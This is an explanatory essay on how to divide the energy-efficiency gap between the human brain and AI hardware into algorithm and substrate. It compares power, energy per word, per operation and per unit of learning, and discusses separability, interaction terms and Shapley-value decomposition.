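# Splitting the energy gap between brains and silicon into algorithm and hardware

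## The question and the terms it needs

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. The computers that train and run the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems use far more. One of the newest chips uses over a thousand watts, and the largest data centers use up to a billion. The efficiency gap is the ratio of the energy an artificial system uses to the energy a brain uses for a given task at a given level of performance. Researchers and forecasters often try to divide this gap between two causes, the algorithm and the substrate. The algorithm is the procedure a system follows, whatever the system is made of. The substrate is the physical material and devices that carry out the procedure, which are living tissue in a brain and silicon chips in a computer.

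Splitting the energy gap between two ordinary computers into algorithm and hardware is close to routine, because an engineer can change the program and the machine separately and measure the effect of each change, but nobody has done this with a brain.

### Twenty watts and a gigawatt

A watt is one joule of energy per second, so the brain's 20 watts add up to about half a kilowatt-hour a day. The 20-watt figure comes from metabolism. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* puts the brain's needs at about 400 kilocalories a day, or a little under 20 watts. According to *Synapses*, an adult brain makes up only 2% of the body's weight but consumes about 49 millilitres of oxygen a minute, some 20% of the resting body's total. Cells release roughly 20 joules for each millilitre of oxygen, which gives about 16 watts. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* uses 15 watts, and *The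 energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* uses 12. The round figure of 20 could therefore be too high by a factor of nearly two, but that error is small compared with the figures for machines.

AI systems do most of their calculating on accelerators, chips that specialise in doing the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. In a June 2026 datasheet, the chip designer NVIDIA assumes 1,800 watts for each of its new Rubin GPUs, compared with 700 watts for its earlier Grace Hopper generation. Tom's Hardware, in *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance*, puts Rubin's final rating at 2,300 watts. AMD rates its MI355X at 1,400 watts. It has not disclosed a figure for the successor, the MI455X, but ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (2026) puts it above 2,000 watts. The chip in Microsoft's *Maia 200* announcement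 uses less, with a limit of 750 watts. One current accelerator therefore uses as much power as 40 to 115 brains.

The processors, memory and networking around the chips also use power. A server with eight Rubin GPUs uses about 24 kilowatts, or 3 kilowatts per GPU, according to NVIDIA's *DGX Rubin NVL8* page. The company's plan for a 100-megawatt site has room for about 40,000 GPUs. The largest sites are ten times bigger. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that computing hardware at the Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle can draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the average demand of the city of San Diego.

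Differences this large are easier to count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A Rubin chip is about two orders of magnitude above a brain, and the New Carlisle site is nearly eight. The second figure is a poor measure of efficiency because it is based on an estimate of capacity rather than actual use, and because such a site can run many separate jobs for many people at once. A fair ratio compares the energy that brains and silicon use on a task, and its size depends heavily on the task and on which energy one counts.

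### What brains and networks do with their energy

The brain's working cells are its roughly 80 billion neurons. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026) describes where neurons' energy goes. Pumps in a neuron's outer membrane keep sodium low and potassium high inside the cell, and this imbalance holds the interior at a voltage often about 60 millivolts below the outside. Incoming signals shift this voltage. If it shifts far enough, channels in the membrane open and the neuron fires a spike, a brief all-or-nothing electrical pulse that travels along its output fibre. The fibre ends in synapses, the junctions with other neurons. At a chemical synapse, the spike releases a substance that makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. A synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse.

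In the regions that handle learning, memory and decisions, a neuron can receive input from about 10,000 others, yet most of the time it does not fire. Synaptic activity is among the largest uses of a neuron's energy. The brain also uses energy to maintain supporting cells, clear debris and remodel connections. Some of its 20 watts therefore goes to keeping tissue alive, and a chip has no comparable use of energy.

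Artificial neural networks are loosely based on this picture but omit most of its detail. An artificial unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. It has no shape, and in the usual designs it does not spike. A network learns by changing its weights, much as a brain changes the strength of its synapses.

The transformer is the type of network behind current language models. It handles text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce the next token, it passes the text through a stack of layers. Each layer uses an operation called attention to gather relevant information from the other tokens, then multiplies the result by large tables of weights. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this multiplication, which involves billions of weights at every step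 whatever the input, with the brain, where only a small fraction of neurons spike at any moment. The contrast is a little too sharp, because many recent transformers have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the weights.

A network uses energy in two phases. During training, a computer runs the network on many examples and adjusts the weights after each batch to reduce its errors. During inference, people use the trained network, normally with its weights fixed. Training can take far more computation than a single inference. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the example of an image classifier that needs about 10<sup>10</sup> arithmetic operations to label one picture and needed about 10<sup>19</sup> to train, a billion times as many. Zador and colleagues estimate that training a frontier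 language model takes around 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity. A brain has no separate training phase, because it learns and acts at the same time on the same 20 watts.

The usual unit for this arithmetic is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP/s (operations per second) measures speed, and FLOP/J (operations per joule) measures energy efficiency. NVIDIA lists a peak of 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for a Rubin GPU when each number takes up 16 bits, and 17.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> when each takes up 8. At 1,800 watts, that comes to about 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/J with 16-bit numbers and 10<sup>13</sup> with 8-bit numbers. The efficiency of a single chip therefore varies by a factor of about four depending on the number format, which programmers choose.

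These are also peak figures, which a chip reaches only if data arrive fast enough, and fetching a number from memory takes far more energy than doing arithmetic on it. There is no agreed figure for the brain. Neurons do not perform floating-point operations, and Chiel and colleagues suggest that the brain's efficiency in such units may stay unknown until someone establishes a biological equivalent of the FLOP.

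### Changing the program or the machine

*Bridging the Band Gap* (2021), a guide to machine learning for device physicists, defines an algorithm as a sequence of operations that performs a computation, independent of implementation. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) explains that designers of digital computers keep hardware and software as separate as they can so that one machine can do as many different jobs as possible. A new chip takes many months to design and manufacture, while a programmer can write and test an algorithm in a day, which *Concepts and Paradigms for Neuromorphic Programming* (2023) gives as the practical reason for keeping the two separate. The separation also lets one program run on many machines. Microsoft, for example, supplies tools for moving models between its Maia chip and other makers' accelerators, and serves OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models on a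 mix of hardware.

An engineer can therefore run the same program on different machines and measure the difference in energy use. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) reports such a test with a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B. In one setting, the model used 6.7 joules per token on NVIDIA's H100 GPU and 4.1 on the H200, a chip of the same generation with larger and faster memory. Both runs used the same program, so the factor of 1.65 is due to the hardware.

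Software can also be changed while the hardware stays fixed. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) ran the same model on four H100 GPUs with different serving software, the program that schedules a model's work on the chips. Two optimised packages used 25–40% less energy per token than a general-purpose one. Changing the model itself can save more. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared two models of similar total size from the same family on NVIDIA's B200 GPU. The mixture-of-experts model, which uses about a tenth of its weights for each token, needed 3.56 times less energy per token than the model that uses all of its weights. That figure doesn't account for the quality of the answers, so it is a pure efficiency gain only if the two models perform equally well.

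Chung and colleagues measured the energy use of 46 models on the H100 and the newer B200, and could compare the two chips for many of them. For language models under matched limits on response time, the B200 used less energy in 63 of 72 comparisons, with a median saving of 35% and a saving of 82% for one large model. In a few cases with tight time limits, the older chips used less energy because several of them working in parallel could meet the limit more efficiently. The benefit of new hardware therefore depended on the program, even with two GPUs from one manufacturer. But the effect on a given model could be measured directly by running it on both chips.

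### Two observations for four combinations

With two algorithms and two substrates there are four possible combinations. For brains and transformers, only two of them exist.

| | On neurons | On silicon |
|---|---|---|
| **The brain's algorithm** | Every human brain | No example |
| **A transformer** | No example | Today's language models |

The two empty cells are the crossed pairings, in which one system's algorithm runs on the other's substrate. Filling either cell would make the comparison look like the tests on GPUs. A chip that ran the brain's algorithm, and did what a brain does, would show how much of the gap remains when only the substrate changes. A transformer in living tissue would show the same with the transformer's algorithm held fixed. For now, every comparison between a brain and a data centre changes the algorithm and the substrate together. People who attribute most of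 the gap to wasteful software can therefore explain every measurement so far, but so can people who attribute most of it to wasteful chips, since any two factors with the right product will fit.

It is also unclear whether the brain has an algorithm that could be moved to a chip. Synapses both store information and take part in the computing, so there is no obvious line between the program and the machine. The same problem arises in neuromorphic computers, which imitate features of nervous systems and often compute directly with the physics of their components. *Concepts and Paradigms for Neuromorphic Programming* points out that the configuration of such a machine can be treated as software, so that changing it runs a new program, or as hardware, so that changing it makes a different physical system. Both descriptions are legitimate, but the same energy saving would be credited to the algorithm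 under the first and to the hardware under the second.

The split matters because people use it to judge what AI could become and how soon. If the gap comes mostly from the algorithm, better software could close much of it on existing chips. New programs can spread in days, and AI systems that do research might find them quickly. If the gap comes mostly from hardware, software improvements will reach a limit, and further gains will have to wait for new devices and the factories to make them. Some forecasts of AI progress assume one of these answers.

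Published views differ on how much of the gap is due to software and how much to hardware. Carlsmith's estimate favours software. He thinks it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, less than the peak of one Rubin GPU, would be enough to match the brain's performance with the right software, though he warns that such software may be very hard to create. His estimate concerns computation and does not directly address energy use. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* emphasises hardware, arguing that present-day semiconductor technology uses too much energy for a superintelligent machine to be possible, though one is possible in principle. Many neuroscientists attribute the gap to both. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* traces the difference in energy to the algorithmic and implementation levels, and Chiel and colleagues call for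 efficiency in both hardware and software. Zador and colleagues identify two causes, the separation of memory from processing in conventional computers and the dense arithmetic of transformers, but do not estimate how much of the gap each explains.

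## Which gap is being explained

People who disagree about how to split the efficiency gap are often talking about different gaps. Comparisons between the brain and a machine can use power, energy per word, energy per elementary operation, or the energy each needs to learn. The results differ by orders of magnitude, and on some measures the brain uses more energy than the machine. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review of brain-inspired computing, works through all but the power comparison. The calculations are short enough to redo, and each depends on choices that could reasonably have been made differently.

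### Power

Comparing the brain's 20 watts with a chip's power ignores how much each gets done. In chat tests by Chung and colleagues, the language model Qwen 3 32B used 0.151 joules per token on a single B200 GPU that handled up to 512 requests at once. A chip drawing 1,000 watts at that efficiency would produce about 6,600 tokens a second, or 3,300 words if a word takes two tokens. A person in conversation says three or four words a second. The chip draws fifty times the brain's power but produces about a thousand times as many words, so it uses less energy per word.

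### Energy per word

Olin-Ammentorp therefore divides the brain's power by its output. Twenty watts is 1,200 joules a minute, and people typically speak about 200 words a minute, so each spoken word takes 6 joules. Most people speak between 100 and 300 words a minute, so the range is 12 to 4 joules per word. For the machines, Olin-Ammentorp took test results for 12 language models on H100 and B200 GPUs from *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) and assumed two tokens per word. The models used clearly less energy per word than a human brain.

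Measurements from 2026 fit this result. Qwen 3 32B uses 0.151 joules per token, or 0.30 joules per word, which is a twentieth of the human figure. That counts only the GPU, and according to Chung and colleagues, accelerators account for 50–70% of a data centre's energy. Including the rest raises the total to 0.4–0.6 joules per word. This is still at most a tenth of the brain's 6 joules, so on this measure the brain has no advantage to divide between algorithm and hardware.

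The energy machines use for a given amount of work is also falling. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, report that early samples of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin system did 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the earlier GB200 system when running the model DeepSeek R1. NVIDIA itself claims up to 30 times as much work for the same energy in long sessions with AI agents (*Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*).

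These low figures depend on batching, which means processing many inputs together so that the chip can use each weight it fetches from memory many times. Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per token at batch size *b* as *m* + *k*/*b*, where *k* is the energy needed to fetch the weights once for the whole batch and *m* is the energy that each input adds. Each token's share of *k* is close to zero in a large batch, but with a single user one token bears all of it.

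The energy a model uses per token depends on how many requests it handles at once. A model with 32 billion 16-bit weights takes up 64 gigabytes. An H100 can read at most about 3.3 terabytes a second from its main memory, so with one user it needs at least 19 milliseconds per token just to read the weights. At half its rated 700 watts, that comes to roughly 7 joules per token, or 14 per word, more than twice the human figure. Chung and colleagues found that larger batches can cut energy per token by a factor of three to five, but the smallest batches they discuss already contained eight requests. The brain works for one person at a time and responds quickly, as a robot working alone would also have to do.

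The human figure is just as open to argument. Someone who is talking also sees, hears, keeps their balance and keeps their brain cells alive. Olin-Ammentorp counts the energy for all of this towards the words because none of it is optional. But *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) reports that goal-directed thinking raises the brain's energy use by only about 5% over rest. For a 20-watt brain, that is 1 watt, or 0.3 joules per word, the same as Qwen uses on its GPU.

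Counting only this extra energy would make the brain look too efficient. Resting activity includes useful work such as consolidating memories, and Jamadar and colleagues describe theoretical work suggesting that a much quieter brain would be slow to start on a new task. The GPU's total also includes static power, which the chip draws even when idle. A fair comparison would subtract the idle load from both totals or from neither.

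The human figure could arguably include the whole body, since a brain needs one. A whole person uses about 100 watts, or 30 joules per word. In a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, Jesse also counts the energy lost between sunlight and food, which raises the human figure by another factor of 100 to 1,000. One commenter objected that nobody includes the inefficiency of solar panels in a processor's energy use. Food production could reasonably be included if power stations and their fuel were too.

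| What is counted | Joules per word |
|---|---|
| Person, extra energy for thinking only | 0.3 |
| Person, whole brain | 6 |
| Person, whole body | 30 |
| Qwen 3 32B in large batches, GPU only | 0.3 |
| Qwen 3 32B in large batches, whole data centre | 0.4–0.6 |
| Model of the same size with one user on an H100, GPU only (rough estimate) | 14 |

Depending on which rows one compares, the machine uses anywhere from a hundredth of the human's energy to almost fifty times as much.

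A word is also a poor unit of work, because some words are worth more than others and some answers need more of them. In *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark*, Chung and colleagues criticise per-token figures for missing how wordy a model is. They found that the average chat response took 717 tokens and 184 joules, while the average response to graduate-level science questions, which models reasoned through, took 6,988 tokens and 4,625 joules. That larger amount of energy would run a human brain for just under four minutes, or for five to eight minutes if the energy used by the rest of the data centre were added. If a specialist needed half an hour for such a question, their brain would use 36,000 joules, so the machine would still be more efficient if its answers were as good.

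*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) accounts for quality by measuring energy per correct answer. It multiplies the energy per token by the number of tokens needed to reach a solution, then divides by the share of answers that are correct, so the result is infinite for a model that is always wrong. Across 19 online services offering the same model, gpt-oss-120B, energy per correct answer varied by a factor of 6.2, partly because some services ran the model with less precise numbers, which lowered its accuracy. Gao and colleagues estimated energy from the chips' rated power and observed speed because they could not measure it inside the providers' data centres. Even so, the results show that the same language model does not have one energy figure that can be compared with a brain's.

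### Energy per operation

Olin-Ammentorp instead compares the smallest steps each system takes: a synaptic event in the brain and an arithmetic operation on a chip. The average neuron fires about 0.7 times a second, and the brain has between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> synapses. Multiplying these gives 0.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> to 7 × 10<sup>14</sup> synaptic events a second. Dividing by the brain's 20 watts gives 3.5 to 35 trillion events per joule, so each event uses between 0.03 and 0.3 trillionths of a joule.

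Most of the 170 AI accelerators in the survey that Olin-Ammentorp used fall below even the lower figure of 3.5 trillion operations per joule. Some chips that work with 4-bit or 8-bit whole numbers approach or exceed it. Olin-Ammentorp extends the trend and suggests that within about a decade, a digital multiplication could use no more energy than a synaptic event.

NVIDIA's Rubin GPU may already match the brain's energy efficiency. Its peak is about 10 trillion 8-bit operations per joule. A synaptic event corresponds to a multiplication and an addition, which count as two operations, so the comparable figure is about 5 trillion per joule, near the bottom of the brain's range.

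The range is uncertain. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* starts from 1.8–3.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> synapses and a firing rate of 0.1 to 2 times a second. At 20 watts, that is about 1 to 32 trillion events per joule. AI Impacts also has to assume that neurons with many synapses fire about as often as those with few, which may be false.

Both estimates divide the brain's whole energy budget among its synaptic events. Jamadar and colleagues estimate that synaptic transmission uses 49% of the energy in grey matter, which contains most synapses. The share is much lower in white matter, which mainly carries long-distance fibres. Counting only the energy of transmission would therefore at least double the brain's events per joule.

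It is harder to decide whether a synaptic event and a multiplication do the same amount of computation. Olin-Ammentorp admits that equating them is reductive. A synapse releases its chemical signal only with some probability. The signal's effect depends on timing and on other chemicals nearby, the synapse's strength changes with use, and the receiving branches of the neuron combine signals in complex ways. If all this detail does useful computation, one event might be equivalent to many multiplications, and the brain would be far more efficient than the figures suggest. If most of it is a by-product of biology, a single multiplication might be enough to represent an event. Attempts to convert brain activity into FLOP for forecasting face the same uncertainty.

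The comparison also leaves out the energy a chip needs to fetch its weights from memory, whereas a synapse stores its strength where the brain uses it. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain's synapses store 59 to 590 terabytes, at 4.7 bits per synapse. The largest memory among the surveyed accelerators held 288 gigabytes, which is 200 to 2,000 times less. A chip could therefore use as little energy as a synapse on arithmetic and still use much more overall.

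Silicon can appear much more efficient than the brain if the basic unit of comparison is different. *Comparing The Intrinsic Hardware Efficiency Of The Human Brain* (Widjaja, 2023), a master's thesis, counts one nerve impulse as one bit of computation, compares it with one switch of a transistor, and concludes that computers are more efficient. But the two units are far from equal, because an impulse can reach thousands of synapses, while a single multiplication takes many transistor switches. The thesis's energy figures for the brain are also inconsistent, with 10<sup>-18</sup> joules per bit in the abstract and 10<sup>-14</sup> to 10<sup>-13</sup> joules per impulse in the main text.

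### Energy to learn

Olin-Ammentorp finds that the brain is far more energy-efficient than silicon at learning. The calculation uses the whole body's 100 watts, since people learn by moving around and gathering experience. Twenty-five years at 100 watts is 7.9 × 10<sup>10</sup> joules, or about 22 megawatt-hours. Olin-Ammentorp equates this with the energy needed to train a language model with 10 billion weights, whereas the brain has 10<sup>14</sup> or more synapses, at least 10,000 times as many.

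A worked example in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) can be used to check this. It assumes six training operations per weight for each token of text, hardware that performs 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations per joule in practice, and 3 × 10<sup>11</sup> tokens. On those assumptions, a model with 10 billion weights would need 1.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations and 7.2 × 10<sup>10</sup> joules, very close to the human figure. But the match depends on the amount of text. With 15 trillion tokens, training the same model would take fifty times as much energy, or 1 gigawatt-hour, enough to raise about 46 people to the age of 25.

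Larger models take more energy to train. Training BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, took 433 megawatt-hours, about six times the 70 megawatt-hours that a person uses in 80 years at 100 watts. Widjaja overstates the difference as several orders of magnitude. The 50 gigawatt-hours that Zador and colleagues estimate for a frontier model would support about 2,300 people to the age of 25 at 100 watts each.

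What a person learns, however, stays in one brain, while a trained model can run on any number of machines. Someone who speaks 200 words a minute for two hours a day over fifty years will say about 440 million words, and dividing the 22 megawatt-hours used for learning among them adds 180 joules to each. If a frontier model takes 50 gigawatt-hours to train and then produces 10<sup>15</sup> tokens, training adds less than 0.4 joules per word. The brain therefore needs far less energy to produce one capable individual, but a heavily used model can use less energy per word even after training is included.

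All of this assumes that human learning starts at birth. Jesse argues that the brain's real training was evolution. The post chooses a bee as the animal comparable to GPT-3, a 2020 language model that took about 10<sup>23.5</sup> FLOP to train, and estimates that evolving the bee took 10<sup>38</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> FLOP. Some commenters replied that a model's training run is more like what a person learns in a single lifetime, and that the genome is more like the program's code. Another commenter thought one lifetime was too little to count, because tens of thousands of children or more have to study Go seriously to produce one world champion, while the Go program MuZero needs a single training run.

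The single-lifetime view seems better for comparing how efficiently the two systems learn, because a training run, like a lifetime, starts from an existing design. A comparison that includes the energy used by evolution should also include the energy used to design the language model and to write the text it learns from. At 6 joules per word, human brains would have used about 12.5 gigawatt-hours to produce 15 trillion tokens of text, over ten times the energy needed to train a 10-billion-weight model on it.

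### Fixing the task and the boundary

Neuroscientists have had a similar dispute about brain scans. After people practise a memory task, scans often show a weaker signal in the regions involved, and researchers have often concluded that the brain has become more efficient. Vartanian, Replete and colleagues (2022), in *What Is Targeted When We Train Working Memory?*, endorse the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack's objection that the signal may be weaker because the brain has switched to a different way of doing the task. The change could be called one of efficiency if the brain did the same computation for the same time and with the same intensity, but used a different amount of energy. Otherwise, calling the brain more efficient may only redescribe the weaker signal without explaining it.

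The same objection applies to brains and machines. A person and a transformer can write the same sentence, but they almost certainly produce it by different computations. Calling one more efficient only restates the ratio of their energy use, without showing whether the algorithm or the hardware is responsible.

Takahashi and Hayashi argue that such comparisons are meaningful only if their terms are explicit. Under their checklist, researchers state which energy flows they include, what they treat as the idle baseline, how long the test lasts and how fast the system works. They recommend measuring total energy within the widest practical boundary and reporting the baseline separately from the energy that the task adds. The 6 joules per spoken word would then be reported as the total, with the 0.3 joules as one part of it. Reporting speed matters because a system can often save energy by working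 more slowly, as when a data centre makes users wait slightly longer so it can run larger batches.

Once the terms are fixed, there are several well-defined gaps instead of one. Suppose a person and a machine answer graduate-level science questions with equal accuracy, and the comparison counts the whole brain and the whole data centre but excludes learning. Based on the average figures from Chung and colleagues, the machine would use less energy whenever the person took more than about eight minutes. Now suppose a robot has to respond immediately, serve one household and learn as it goes. The brain would probably be much more efficient, and Olin-Ammentorp would attribute this mainly to the energy used by memory, the dependence on batching and the limits of current learning methods. The two gaps have different causes, so a split between algorithm and hardware calculated for one cannot simply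 be applied to the other.

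## When a ratio splits into two factors

Let E(*a*, *h*) be the energy that algorithm *a* needs on substrate *h* to do an agreed task at an agreed level of performance, counted within an agreed boundary. The efficiency gap is then E(transformer, silicon) divided by E(brain, neurons). The crossed pairings, E(brain, silicon) and E(transformer, neurons), would also have values if anyone could build those systems. Anyone who splits the gap into algorithm and substrate is making a claim about all four energies, even if they mention only two.

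### The condition for a clean split

The gap splits cleanly if each algorithm has one number *f*(*a*), each substrate has one number *g*(*h*), and multiplying the two gives the energy of every pairing:

E(*a*, *h*) = *f*(*a*) × *g*(*h*)

Energy use of this form is separable. In the simplest case, *f* is the number of operations an algorithm needs and *g* is the energy a substrate uses per operation. Moving from neurons to silicon then multiplies the energy by the same factor whichever algorithm is running.

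The reverse also holds. If silicon takes ten times as much energy as neurons for both algorithms, one can set *g* to 1 for neurons and 10 for silicon, let *f* be each algorithm's energy on neurons, and recover all four energies. A clean split therefore exists exactly when the cost is separable. With all four numbers in hand, the test takes one line, because a separable cost always satisfies

E(brain, neurons) × E(transformer, silicon) = E(brain, silicon) × E(transformer, neurons).

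Real programs use several kinds of operation, which is enough to break the rule. In an invented example, chip 1 uses 1 unit of energy for an arithmetic operation and 100 to fetch a number from memory, while chip 2 uses 2 and 10. Program A does 1,000 arithmetic operations and 1 fetch, and program B does 100 arithmetic operations and 10 fetches. On chip 1, both programs use 1,100 units. On chip 2, program A uses 2,010 units and program B uses 300. An engineer would therefore find the programs equally efficient on chip 1 but program B nearly seven times as efficient on chip 2.

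When algorithms use several kinds of operation, their energy use is sure to split into an algorithm factor and a hardware factor only if they all use the operations in the same proportions, or if the relative energy each operation takes is the same on every substrate. Brains and chips are unlikely to meet either condition. Chips have to fetch their weights and synapses don't, so the energy used for memory relative to arithmetic differs between them. Their algorithms probably also use operations in different proportions, because evolution probably favoured procedures that suit neurons, while engineers chose the transformer partly because it suits GPUs. Separability is therefore a strong assumption for brains and chips, and it needs justification.

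### Multiplication does no harm

Two causes can have separate shares even if their effects multiply. This would be the case if silicon took 10 times as much energy as neurons for any algorithm, and a transformer took 100 times as much as the brain's algorithm on any substrate.

| Energy, with the brain at 1 | On neurons | On silicon |
|---|---|---|
| **The brain's algorithm** | 1 | 10 |
| **A transformer** | 100 | 1,000 |

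The gap is a factor of 1,000, with the substrate contributing a factor of 10 and the algorithm a factor of 100. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, so on a log scale the substrate accounts for one third of the gap and the algorithm for two thirds, regardless of which changes first.

The order does matter if one counts raw units of energy. The brain uses 1 unit and a transformer on silicon uses 1,000, a difference of 999. Changing the substrate first raises the energy from 1 to 10, so the substrate accounts for 9 of the 999 units. Changing the algorithm first raises the energy from 1 to 100, and changing the substrate then raises it to 1,000, so the substrate accounts for 900. The same tenfold increase from silicon therefore makes up less than 1% or about 90% of the extra energy, depending on which change comes first.

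Logarithms are the natural scale for a gap that is a ratio, and they suit any question about how many times more efficient a system could become. Raw units are better for questions about electricity bills, but the saving from one change then depends on whether the other has already been made. Replacing the silicon in a machine that uses 1,000 units of energy would save 900 units, but it would save only 9 if the algorithm had already been replaced.

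Medical researchers face the same choice of scale. According to *Causal models in epidemiology*, the joint effect of two exposures on a chronic disease may be the sum of their separate effects, the product, or something else, and researchers have found it hard to tell which. Risks that multiply appear independent on a logarithmic scale, even though they appear to interact on an additive one.

### When the effect of one factor depends on the other

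Logarithms don't help if the size of one factor depends on the other. The next table illustrates this with invented numbers. The energy gap between the brain and a transformer on silicon is a factor of 100, but running the brain's algorithm on silicon or a transformer on brain hardware is very wasteful.

| Energy, with the brain at 1 (invented) | On neurons | On silicon |
|---|---|---|
| **The brain's algorithm** | 1 | 10<sup>5</sup> |
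| **A transformer** | 10<sup>8</sup> | 10<sup>2</sup> |

If we start with the brain and change the substrate first, moving the brain's algorithm to silicon raises the energy by five orders of magnitude, and replacing that algorithm with a transformer then lowers it by three. On this route, the substrate causes the gap and the algorithm reduces it. If we change the algorithm first, running a transformer on neurons raises the energy by eight orders of magnitude, and moving it to silicon then lowers it by six, so the algorithm now causes the gap. Both routes end at 100 times the brain's energy, and there is no arithmetic reason to prefer either.

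The interaction term measures how far the four numbers are from being separable. It equals the logarithm of the gap minus the separate effects of changing only the substrate and only the algorithm, which here is 2 − 5 − 8 = −11. If the two changes had been independent, making both would have raised the energy by 13 orders of magnitude. It actually rises by 2, and the difference of 11 is due to the fit between the transformer and silicon, and between the brain's algorithm and neurons. The term is the same when starting from a transformer on silicon. Changing only the algorithm then raises the energy by three orders of magnitude, changing only the substrate raises it by six, and changing both lowers it by two. The interaction term is therefore −2 − 3 − 6 = −11.

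Changing the scale can remove some interactions, as it did for the one in raw units in the earlier table. It can't remove this one, because silicon is worse than neurons for the brain's algorithm but better for the transformer, and any rescaling that keeps larger energies larger preserves that reversal. Biologists know this pattern well from organisms that differ in their genes. *Why does the magnitude of genotype‐by‐environment interaction vary?* counts an interaction whenever genetic types differ more in some environments than in others, including cases where the types switch ranks between environments.

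Large interactions also occur within AI, where researchers can test combinations of improvements directly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured the compute-equivalent gain from better ways of training language models, meaning the factor by which they cut the computation needed to reach the same performance. Starting from the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, it measured the gain from each of several improvements separately, including the move to transformers. The product of these gains was 21.7, but the improvements combined gave a gain of only 7.9. In base-10 logarithms, that is an interaction of about −0.4, which is small compared with the invented −11 but makes the prediction almost three times too high.

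The advantage of transformers also depended on how much computation Gundlach and colleagues used. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much computation as transformers to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The researchers extrapolated that better algorithms between 2012 and 2023 gave a total gain of about 3,360-fold for a large 2023 training run, but only about 20-fold for a run of 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP. They compare this with the roughly 32-fold improvement that ten years of Moore's law would give, as the number of transistors on a chip keeps doubling. By this comparison, algorithms improved far more than hardware for the large run but less than hardware for the small one. These results concern computation rather than energy, and every machine was silicon.

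### Two observations leave two unknowns

In the invented table, all four numbers were given. For real brains and transformers, researchers can measure only two of them. Suppose again that the gap is 100. Let *x* be the logarithm of E(brain, silicon) and *y* the logarithm of E(transformer, neurons), both with the brain's own energy set to 1. Then:

- changing the substrate first gives the substrate *x* and the algorithm 2 − *x*;
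- changing the algorithm first gives the algorithm *y* and the substrate 2 − *y*;
- the interaction term is 2 − *x* − *y*.

The 2 in each expression comes from the observed gap, which puts no limit on *x* or *y*. Better measurements of brains and data centres would make the 2 more precise but leave everything else just as uncertain.

Assuming that energy use is separable makes the interaction term zero, so *x* + *y* = 2, but *x* could still be anything. If *x* is 2, the whole gap is due to the substrate, and if *x* is 0, it is all due to the algorithm. Finding the split still requires a figure for one crossed pairing. Without separability, it requires figures for both, because *x* alone gives the split along only one route. Some people have made rough estimates for the crossed pairings, and their splits can be no more accurate than those estimates.

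### Averaging over the orders

If the answer depends on the order, one remedy is to average it over every order. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised this method in 1953 for games in which players earn more together than apart. If the players join one at a time, a player's Shapley value is the amount they add to the total when they join, averaged over all possible orders. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* gives the general formula and the axioms from which Shapley derived it.

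Economists use the same method to divide an outcome among its causes. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) lists four properties that no other rule combines. The contributions add up to the total, and they do not depend on the order in which one removes the causes. A cause that never changes the outcome gets zero. If the outcome is a sum of parts, each cause's contribution is the sum of its contributions to those parts.

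Two causes can change in only two orders. In the invented example, the algorithm's effect is +8 if it changes first and −3 if it changes second, which averages to +2.5. The substrate's effects are +5 and −6, which average to −0.5. The two averages add up to 2, the total change. Starting with the separate effects of +8 and +5 and giving each cause half of the −11 interaction produces the same averages.

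That equal division comes from the requirement to treat all causes alike. The rule is sensible for sharing winnings among players with equal claims, but no fact about neurons or chips shows that the algorithm and its substrate should each be credited with half the effect of their match. Audoly and colleagues work through an example in which one variable has no effect unless another is present, yet is still credited with half of their joint effect.

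Averaging also doesn't settle which scale to use. In the separable example with factors of 10 and 100, the substrate's average share is one third on a logarithmic scale. In raw units, its average contribution is 454.5 (the mean of 9 and 900) out of a total gap of 999, or 45%.

AI researchers have used Shapley values to divide AI's progress between better algorithms and greater computing power. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) compared pairs of older and newer image-recognition systems and, for most pairs, attributed between 25% and 70% of the improvement to algorithms. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a statistical model to about 230 language models and attributed 5–40% of the improvement to algorithms and 60–95% to larger models and datasets. Both papers used Shapley values because their statistical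 models were nonlinear, so the coefficients did not directly give each factor's share.

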